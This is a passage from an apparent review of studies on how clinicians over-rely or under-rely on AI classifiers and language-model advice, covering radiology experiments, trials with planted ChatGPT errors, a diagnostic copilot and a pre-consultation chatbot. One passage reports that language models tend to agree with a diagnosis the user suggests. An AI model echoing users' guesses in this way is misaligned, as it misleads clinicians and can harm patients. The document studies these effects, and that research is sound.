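These results do not mean that the AI misled inexperienced radiologists 80% of the time, because some might have misjudged the 12 mammograms without it, and some may have chosen a category that was neither correct nor the AI's. The experiment did not measure how radiologists performed without AI, so the 60-point gap also includes any help from correct suggestions. The scoring also counted a radiologist who chose category 2 instead of 1 as wrong, though both mean that the image shows no sign of cancer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested percentages from an LLM on breast images, instead groups categories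 that lead to the same management.

The radiologists also showed some under-reliance, choosing a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggested one was correct. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, but the very experienced group resisted wrong suggestions much better. That group had only five members, who together gave 60 ratings on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions.

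In a small 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI marks and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. The false marks therefore made inexperienced readers worse than they had been alone. Some of them may have become only slightly suspicious, however, since any rating above "unremarkable" counts as a change.

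Wrong advice may similarly reduce clinicians' accuracy when they think it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label. Part of what Dratsch and colleagues observed may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which their experiment couldn't test because it had no human adviser for comparison.

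### A biased model and its explanations

The second experiment from 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues), did measure clinicians' unaided accuracy. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. The first two cases came without AI. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had systematically biased. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

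Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% CI 7.2 to 15.5), to 61.7%. If these effects stayed constant, a model would lower accuracy overall once more than about one in five of its predictions were biased. In practice, the effects would probably change with the proportion of biased predictions.

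The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the loss came mainly from reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. Either a lower threshold for diagnosis or interpretive bias would produce that pattern.

Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased model, the researchers deliberately had these images highlight only areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. But accuracy with the biased model and its explanations was 63.9%, only 2.3 points higher than without the explanations. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. Even with such obvious flaws, though, the explanations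 did not prevent most of the harm.

Explanations also made little difference in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding a map of the pixels behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rates the study among the least prone to bias. The study measured overall accuracy, whereas Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could expose a faulty model.

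### Labels that outlast the evidence

The clinicians in these experiments had no chance to learn from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors that chance in two experiments with 105 and 118 participants, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, who described themselves as doctors. Participants decided whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and after each decision they learned whether that patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless.

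In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the lower rate, about ten more of the 30 patients in the second group went without a useful drug, and about five fewer would recover. The doctors later rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving averages of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

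In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. The AI's labels cannot account for all of this overestimate, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, which psychologists call an illusion of causality. The difference of about 20 points between the two ratings shows the labels' influence.

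Following a label also affects the evidence a doctor collects. At the average treatment rates in the second experiment, a doctor would see about 16 recoveries after treatment in the "highly sensitive" group and only 8 in the other. The drug then seems to work better in the first group, though the recovery rate is 70% in both. She would have to compare treated with untreated patients to discover that the drug does nothing, and she would have left only six or seven untreated in the "highly sensitive" group. Consistent with this account, doctors who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective. However, this correlation could also arise because doctors who already believed in the drug prescribed more of it.

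In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI in general nor their ratings of this system's reliability detectably affected how often they gave the drug. Lay participants in an earlier study by the same team showed the same pattern with labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to AI, so the label may matter more than its source.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody told them that the system was untested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. These reasons justify the early decisions better than the final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. The experiments show how doctors can keep trusting a label despite contrary evidence. They are less convincing about how often this happens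 in clinics, where doctors would also have histories, test results and colleagues to consult.

### Too little weight and double counting

Other research has found the opposite tendency, in which clinicians give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied whether doctors should keep a role when they have information that the AI lacks. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays in the experiment. The AI's advice came as probabilities. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, and overlooked the overlap between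 the AI's evidence and their own, an error known as correlation neglect.

Correlation neglect is easiest to see with odds. Suppose that 20% of patients like Mrs Lind have cancer, so the odds are 1 to 4. Her radiologist notices that the nodule has an irregular edge, which is four times as common in cancers as in harmless nodules. The odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. A classifier that looks at the same scan also returns 50%. A simple formula describes how he might combine the two:

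Final odds = baseline odds × own evidence × (AI's evidence)^k

The clinician's own evidence and the AI's each have a value of 4. The exponent k is the weight he gives the AI's evidence, from 0 if he ignores it to 1 if he treats it as fully separate from his own.

| | The AI used the same irregular edge | The AI used a separate clue of equal strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct probability** | 50% | 80% |
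| **Radiologist gives the AI full weight (k = 1)** | 80% | 80% |
| **Radiologist gives the AI half weight (k = ½)** | 67% | 67% |

If the classifier relied only on the edge, its prediction adds no new information, and the radiologist should stay at 50%, because giving it full weight would count the edge twice. If it detected something he could not see, such as a subtle texture, the correct figure is 80%. A radiologist who always gives the AI half weight reaches 67% in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second. No fixed level of trust in the AI is right for both cases, so he needs to know what its prediction is based on, which he can't learn from the percentage alone.

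He can over-rely on the classifier in this way without skipping any checks. He may examine the edge carefully, and that examination leads him to count it twice. The error is also hard to detect with RAIR and RSR, the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. If an old scar caused the irregular edge, he and the classifier may both start out wrong. The measures exclude such cases, even though the classifier's agreement may have discouraged him from asking for the earlier scan.

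Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when correlation neglect makes AI advice harmful. They divide the effect of advice into two parts:

Benefit of AI advice = value of its new information − loss from combining it badly

Additional information never makes someone who combines evidence perfectly do worse on average, because they can ignore it, but it can hurt a person who counts shared evidence twice. In the model, when little of the AI's information duplicates the clinician's, even a clinician who neglects the overlap benefits. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the clinician worse, but a sufficiently capable one still helps. When overlap is high, a clinician with AI advice never outperforms the better of the unaided clinician and the AI alone. This result is theoretical and assumes that clinicians never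 learn to combine the evidence better. But a radiologist and a scan classifier often examine the same image, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

Automation neglect is compatible with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, because the same person can underuse good predictions and overuse bad ones. This will happen if a clinician cannot tell them apart and shifts their estimate about halfway towards every prediction, as the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment roughly did. The form of the advice may also matter. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished answer on the scale they had to use, whereas Agarwal's received a probability to combine with their own judgement. The experiments differ in too many other respects to isolate the effect of the advice's form.

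Later work has found both tendencies. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports automation neglect among its participants, who gave weight to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, counts ten that described over-reliance or related biases. Other studies in the review described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or whose trust collapsed after they saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected.

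### Classifiers in routine use

Clinicians in experiments know that researchers are watching and that their errors won't harm patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied actual patient care, using 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists interpreted between 2012 and 2024, before and after a health system introduced an embolism classifier. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans the classifier flagged and agreed with 97% of its negative results.

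The rarity of clots explains much of this gap, which the researchers interpret as a greater readiness to accept negative results. A radiologist who ignored the AI and called 10% of scans positive at random would agree with 90% of its negatives and 10% of its positives. Compared with those figures, the agreement on positives is more striking than the agreement on negatives. High agreement on positives or negatives is not evidence of over-reliance, since two accurate readers working separately would also usually agree.

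Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the positive results were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because the records contain neither the radiologists' unaided readings nor an independent diagnosis for each scan.

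The overall diagnosis rate is rough evidence of whether radiologists began accepting flags they would earlier have rejected. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so that change alone would have raised diagnoses by about two per 100 scans. The rate barely changed, from 10.1% before the AI to 10.3% afterwards, but it had always fluctuated between about 7% and 14% from month to month, and a fall in other diagnoses could have offset a rise.

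Several findings from experiments and reviews did not clearly recur in these records. Experience had no detectable relationship with agreement. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive results on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts. The lower rate at night is consistent with fatigue, but chance could easily produce that difference. For the typical radiologist, nearly all alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she often had a chance to form an impression first. Anchoring may therefore be weaker than in experiments that show the AI's answer from the start.

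Radiologists who hovered over the AI's key image for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of its positives. Agreement was 81% both among those who seldom hovered (8% of alerts) and among those who hovered most (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who seldom hovered were bypassing the AI, while those who hovered most were vetting it. If so, the same rejection rate can result from either inattention or careful checking.

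Some of the variation between radiologists is probably noise. In the final years, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's positives, while the most sceptical rejected about half. But the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month, which would produce around seven positives a year. A radiologist with a true rejection rate of 12% would reject none of seven about 40% of the time.

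Follow-up scans also do not show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither radiologist nor AI found a clot on 54% of the second scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems by measuring whether patients fare better when their doctors have the AI. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the scan-reading workload fell by 44%. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook many cancers that it rated as low risk, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per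 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

The radiologists in MASAI may still have had automation bias, following some wrong advice while gaining more from right advice. But the trial does show that we can infer little about the net effect of an accurate tool from the collapse in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Readers in experiments also see far more disease than they would in screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) wanted to study how high prevalence and AI affect radiologists, so half of the mammograms they selected were from women with cancer.

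A deployed tool may also be much less accurate than its users assume. Sánchez cites an external test of a sepsis prediction model already in clinical use, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis would therefore receive a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A doctor who sees one score at a time cannot easily discover this, because a single wrong score looks like bad luck and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many scores with outcomes.

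### Detection without the AI

Clinicians who have used an AI for months may also perform differently when it is absent. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may become cancer, on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, this software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, the share in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% before doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards.

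This fall cannot be automation bias in the usual sense, because the doctors had no advice on the screen to follow. They may have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas, which researchers call deskilling. They may equally have kept the ability but become used to waiting for the AI to mark adenomas, so they searched less actively without it. The second explanation is closer to complacency, which a reminder or a few unassisted sessions might correct, whereas a doctor who had lost the skill would need to practise it again.

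The study's result may reflect changes in patients, staffing or workload rather than an effect of AI. It compared the same kind of examination before and after AI was introduced, without randomly assigning some doctors to continue without it. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as an established harm. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use the software or not for several months, test all of them without it, and test them again after a period of unassisted practice.

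Deskilling and automation bias could reinforce each other. A doctor who relies on the software's marks gets less practice at searching for adenomas, and as her skill declines, she becomes less able to notice the ones the software misses. The harmful-switch rate counts only cases in which her first answer was right, so it would not capture that decline.

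## Reliance on diagnostic and treatment advice from language models

A doctor who consults an LLM usually decides when to ask and what to tell it, unlike a radiologist who receives an embolism alert. The LLM's reply is a whole argument, often with a leading diagnosis, alternatives, reasons and next steps, and reading it can replace the doctor's own search for alternatives. These differences affect which of the model's errors she encounters and how likely she is to catch them.

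### Choosing when to ask

A doctor who can choose when to consult an LLM will probably do so for the cases she finds hard. Suppose she sees 100 patients. On her own, she would correctly diagnose 90% of the 70 cases she is confident about and half of the 30 she is unsure about. The LLM is right 90% of the time in both groups, and its errors are unrelated to hers.

| | 70 confident cases | 30 unsure cases |
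|---|---|---|
| **Doctor wrong, LLM right (possible corrections)** | 6.3 | 13.5 |
| **Doctor right, LLM wrong (possible harmful switches)** | 6.3 | 1.5 |

If the LLM's answer appeared for every patient, it could correct up to 19.8 of the clinician's wrong diagnoses and lead her to abandon up to 7.8 correct ones. If she consults it only when unsure, she misses 6.3 possible corrections and avoids 6.3 possible harmful switches. Optional consultation therefore prevents most of the potential harm in this example, but it leaves her confident mistakes uncorrected.

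The example overstates the LLM's usefulness by assuming that it is as accurate on her hard cases as on her easy ones. If it were right in only 60% of the cases she was unsure about, it could correct nine of her errors but change six of her right answers to wrong ones. She is also least able to recognise a wrong answer in these cases.

### Wording the question

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) recorded what doctors typed when they could ask ChatGPT their own questions about treating a heart patient. Many pasted in the whole case or the question they had to answer. Others asked something narrower, such as whether guidelines recommend a certain class of drug. One said that the blood-pressure drug nifedipine was unsuitable and asked whether that was correct.

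Clinicians can ask an LLM a leading question, which they cannot do with a nodule classifier. Suppose a GP tells an LLM that a 61-year-old former smoker has a new 14 mm lung nodule, and asks how best to biopsy it. The nodule is not new, but the LLM may still describe the biopsy faultlessly, and a detailed answer makes the GP's plan look as though somebody has reviewed it. The advice is wrong for this patient but would have been right if the GP's description had been accurate, so it is debatable whether he has over-relied on the LLM.

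LLMs also tend to agree with a diagnosis the user suggests. A GP who writes "probably cancer" and gets a paragraph supporting that diagnosis may count his own opinion twice, much as a radiologist can count an irregular edge twice when a classifier has also used it. The GP would learn more by giving the model the findings without his diagnosis.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

The trial by Qazi and colleagues, posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, is the most direct test of whether doctors follow an LLM's mistakes. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model. The researchers supplied ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case, so the trial did not test how doctors word their questions.

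Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Half could read ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. Everyone could also use conventional reference sources. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

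| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| **Score for leading diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the first difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points. Both adjusted differences are larger than the raw ones (11.6 and 14.4 points), which can happen when two groups as small as 22 differ by chance in other ways.

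These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations because the second group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If it did as well on those three as the first group, it averaged about 62% on the three with errors, and the adjusted difference of 14 points would be 28 points on the flawed cases. If the roughly 30% who never consulted ChatGPT also lost nothing, the rest lost an average of about 40 points on those cases. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimates, so the true losses may have been smaller.

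*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial's preprint, also reports that scores varied more in the group with errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. One would expect this if some answers became much worse while others barely changed. A small loss on every answer would have lowered the average without spreading the scores so widely.

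The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the wrong advice made doctors perform worse than they would have unaided or only deprived them of help. The main result, a loss of 14 points, comes from comparing an LLM whose recommendations were all left unaltered with one that had errors in half of them, which is not quite a choice any hospital faces.

The trial also did not include doctors who had not taken the course, so the training may have helped without being enough to prevent automation bias. The high rate of errors may have made participants warier than they would be in practice, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an LLM makes on its own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians that again placed errors in three of six recommendations, this time from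 ChatGPT-5.1. Unlike the first trial, it gave the errors to both groups, to test a warning.

### A copilot that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors with and without AI. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. GPT-4o played the patients, using written cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, a copilot built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini listened to the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggested questions. In the other 120, the doctors saw no suggestions and were not allowed to look anything up.

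Like an embolism alert, the copilot's advice reached the doctors without their having to request it. They still influenced the advice, because the copilot had only the information they had elicited from the patient.

Each doctor could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

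To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the copilot in the background of consultations where doctors worked without AI. They could then count how often a doctor made the same mistake as the copilot without having seen its suggestion.

| | Doctors saw the suggestion | Doctors did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Copilot wrong, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it** | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
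| **Copilot right, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it** | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors who saw the copilot's incorrect suggestion made the same mistake 57% of the time, but doctors working on their own made it 40% of the time (right-hand column), presumably because misleading cases can lead doctors and software to the same error. Only the difference, about 17 points, could be due to seeing the suggestion. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal.

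The denominators in the second row are the number of consultations minus the number of wrong copilot suggestions. On these crude figures, seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, almost exactly as much as seeing a wrong one did. The doctors seem to have shifted towards the copilot's suggestions without distinguishing right ones from wrong ones. They still gained overall because its main suggestion was right in nearly two-thirds of consultations.

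The counts also suggest that some doctors who saw a wrong suggestion would otherwise have been right. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations with the copilot and 61 without it. Subtracting those that matched a correct suggestion leaves six right diagnoses among the 51 consultations in which doctors saw a wrong suggestion (12%), and 14 among the 47 in which the wrong suggestion was hidden (30%). Cusacovich and colleagues did not report this comparison, and it does not account for the same doctors and cases recurring.

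The copilot appeared to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where it fell by 7.7 points. This pattern is partly an artefact, because the researchers ranked cases by how well the doctors without AI had done on them. A case that those doctors got right by luck would count as easy, and the doctors with AI would look worse on it even if the copilot had no effect. The reverse would happen with hard cases.

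At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot. The ban on looking things up probably also exaggerated the benefit, since a family doctor who suspects a rare disease can normally consult a guideline or a colleague.

### Doctors who gained little from GPT-4

Some of the earliest trials found that physicians relied too little on language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases in late 2023 with conventional resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

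This could mean that doctors rejected good advice, which would be under-reliance, or that they never received it. The researchers could give GPT-4 a complete case and full instructions. A doctor who asked it one narrow question would have received a narrow answer, and may never have seen the diagnosis behind the model's high score. The averages do not separate these two groups of doctors, and better prompting would help only those who never received the good advice.

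A chest-pain study provides some evidence that physicians do not generally refuse advice from language models. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing breathlessness after a walk, then answered four multiple-choice questions. They could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. For the first two questions, they read a response the researchers had prepared, and for the last two, they typed their own questions to the chatbot. After consulting GPT-4, average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor.

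Much of the improvement came from the first question, on where to send the patient. Initially, 12% of doctors chose the correct answer, aspirin and the emergency department, while 62% preferred an urgent stress test within two or three days. The study shows that doctors will change a wrong answer to a better one, but it included no planted errors, so it could not show how often bad advice would lead them to drop a correct answer.

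When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Most of the physicians had started with that answer, so this advice would have confirmed their mistake. RAIR and RSR do not measure this effect.

### Treatment advice

Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, gives the example of a 2 cm nodule found by chance in the upper part of a lung. An immediate biopsy might suit a hospital patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans might suit someone with a limited life expectancy. A doctor who follows sound general advice from an LLM can therefore still treat a patient badly if the LLM was not given a relevant fact about that patient.

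In the trial, 92 physicians answered questions about five cases whose details emerged in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those with only conventional resources scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. This time the physicians with access did about as well as the model, but the scores don't show whether they copied its answers or rejected some of its good advice and made up the loss with their own knowledge.

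The scoring could not detect over-reliance, because graders gave points for correct statements but deducted none for wrong ones, even dangerous ones. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the GPT-4 group's advantage to 3.7 points. The physicians with GPT-4 spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, so they do not seem to have used it mainly to save effort.

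Graders separately rated the answers for possible harm. They judged that 4.2% of answers from the GPT-4 group and 2.9% from the other group were highly likely to cause harm, and that 7.7% and 7.5%, respectively, could cause severe harm. These figures give no sign of widespread harm from bad advice, but the trial produced too few dangerous answers to rule out a modest increase.

Inexperience may explain some of the differences between these trials. Only 24% of the physicians in the treatment trial used LLMs at least weekly. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion to Qazi's trial, tested 60 licensed physicians who had first received AI training. Cusacovich and colleagues take the later trials to suggest that the benefit may depend more on training or structured workflows than on access alone. If so, doctors who learn to get more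 out of an LLM will also receive more of its errors. Qazi's participants still followed some erroneous LLM advice after 20 hours of instruction.

### A chatbot's report before the appointment

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined automation bias among doctors treating real patients. The chatbot, PreA, interviews patients on a phone before they see a specialist, then writes a report with their medical history, preliminary diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with a member of staff, or go without it. The 111 specialists read each report just before the patient came in.

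Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. To test whether the specialists were adopting PreA's content, the researchers trained a classifier on 876 sets of clinical notes to identify which patients had used the chatbot. The classifier did no better than chance. The two groups' notes also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. Tao and colleagues call these results compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the LLM's content.

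There is good evidence that doctors did not paste PreA's text into their notes, but the researchers had made that nearly impossible by showing the report only on the patient's phone. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the report and writes it down in her own words, her note looks ordinary. Counting her diagnoses would not reveal the error either, because a wrong diagnosis counts the same as a right one.

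Other results do not rule out some influence of PreA on specialists. In a sample of 576 patients who had used PreA, its diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the others the specialist had not recorded a diagnosis. When the specialist had recorded one, the two agreed in more than 90% of cases, although the researchers counted any accepted alternative as agreement. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features.

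High agreement may mean only that PreA was usually right, or that many patients had common complaints. Cusacovich and colleagues could subtract the agreement that arises without any influence, because their copilot also ran with its output hidden. The PreA trial has no such baseline, because PreA produced no hidden reports for the patients who did not use it. The trial also had no independent diagnosis for each patient, so nobody can tell whether a doctor who agreed with PreA was wrong to do so.

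PreA's design may nevertheless have protected the specialists from automation bias. They had to write their own notes and met the patient right after reading the report, so they could ask about anything that seemed odd. The trial did not compare this arrangement with one in which doctors could copy the text, and it cannot show how much either feature mattered.

### From written cases to patients

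Much of a doctor's work is selecting the relevant facts, and in a written case somebody has already done this. The LLM and the doctor also usually receive the same facts. At the bedside, the doctor has to notice a sign before she can type it. In the chest-pain study, the physicians had to read the patient's heart tracing themselves, while the text given to GPT-4 stated that it was abnormal. The researchers doubt that this affected the result, because the patient would have been in the same risk category either way. But a doctor who overlooks an abnormality in a real patient will leave it out of her question, and the LLM's advice will be based on an incomplete account.

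Vignettes could also exaggerate the danger. A doctor treating a patient can order a test, call a colleague or wait to see whether the treatment works, and any of these may expose a wrong diagnosis before it does harm. Unlike participants in a vignette trial, she is also responsible for what happens to the patient.

Qazi's participants had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, nearly three times as long as the usual consultation in Tao's hospitals. A doctor with four minutes may not open a chatbot, which protects her from its errors, but if an AI-generated report is already waiting, she has little time to check it. Vignette trials are therefore better evidence that trained doctors can accept a wrong argument than of how often they will do so at work.

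Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, a successor to GPT-4, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. A doctor who ignores advice this accurate will reject more correct diagnoses than one who ignored GPT-4, so under-reliance has become more harmful. Over-reliance may cause fewer errors, since less of the advice is wrong. But a doctor who has seen hundreds of good answers has less reason to check the next one, and the remaining errors are likely to fall in cases where she would have struggled to notice them.

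## How generated explanations and citations change reliance

A classifier may give a radiologist only its conclusion, as a probability such as 82%. An LLM's answer may add polished prose, expressions of certainty, a chain of reasons, alternative diagnoses and citations. Each addition could help the radiologist find a mistake in the answer, or persuade them that they don't need to look for one.

### Fluency, confidence and emphasis

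Clear writing makes an argument easier to inspect. If an LLM writes "the nodule is new, so she needs a biopsy", the radiologist can see at once that the advice depends on the nodule being new, which he might miss in a rambling answer. But fluency also removes a warning he would get from a human colleague. A trainee who doesn't understand a case often hesitates or contradicts himself, whereas an LLM can write equally smoothly about a correct diagnosis and an invented one.

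An LLM's stated confidence helps clinicians if it varies with accuracy. "Probably cancer, unless an older scan shows the same nodule" would prompt a radiologist to look for evidence that makes cancer unlikely, while "Clearly cancer" would discourage that search. If the LLM's "clearly" answers are right no more often than its "probably" answers, the wording encourages clinicians to rely too much on the "clearly" answers and too little on the "probably" ones.

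Laboratory experiments give some support to showing users how uncertain an answer is. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface for checking LLM answers about research, describes one experiment where uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance and another where highlighting confidence helped people catch errors. In a third, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but often took people longer and did not reliably improve their ability to tell when to rely on the LLM. Participants may have followed less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

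An LLM can also mislead with statements that are true. "An 82% chance of cancer" and "an 18% chance that it is harmless" contain the same information, but a doctor may respond to them differently. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use the term rhetorical misalignment for presentation that leads to a worse decision than the information warrants:

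Loss = expected result for a rational reader − expected result for the actual reader

This formula attributes the whole loss to presentation. A stubborn doctor who ignored good advice, however neutral its wording, would also add to it.

Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people through Prolific who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read an analysis by one of eight LLMs and could then revise their answers. Over 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and participants made a harmful change in 2.81% of trials. When their first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, they abandoned the right answer 10.3% of the time, which corresponds to an RSR of about 90%. When their first answer was wrong and the LLM's was right, they reached the right answer only 36.4% of the time. They therefore under-relied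 on the LLMs much more than they over-relied.

Some of the harmful changes probably had little to do with wrong advice, because participants also abandoned 5.6% of their right answers when the LLM's answer was right. Their comments suggest how this can happen. One participant answered a question about cervical cancer correctly, then switched after reading that the virus behind it disrupts the cell cycle, which is true but made another option look better. Another dropped a right answer about earwax because the analysis raised the possibility of unnoticed hearing loss, although the patient reported hearing well.

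The researchers classed 58.9% of the coded comments as deference to the AI as an expert source. However, participants wrote them after learning the correct answers, so hindsight may have affected what they remembered.

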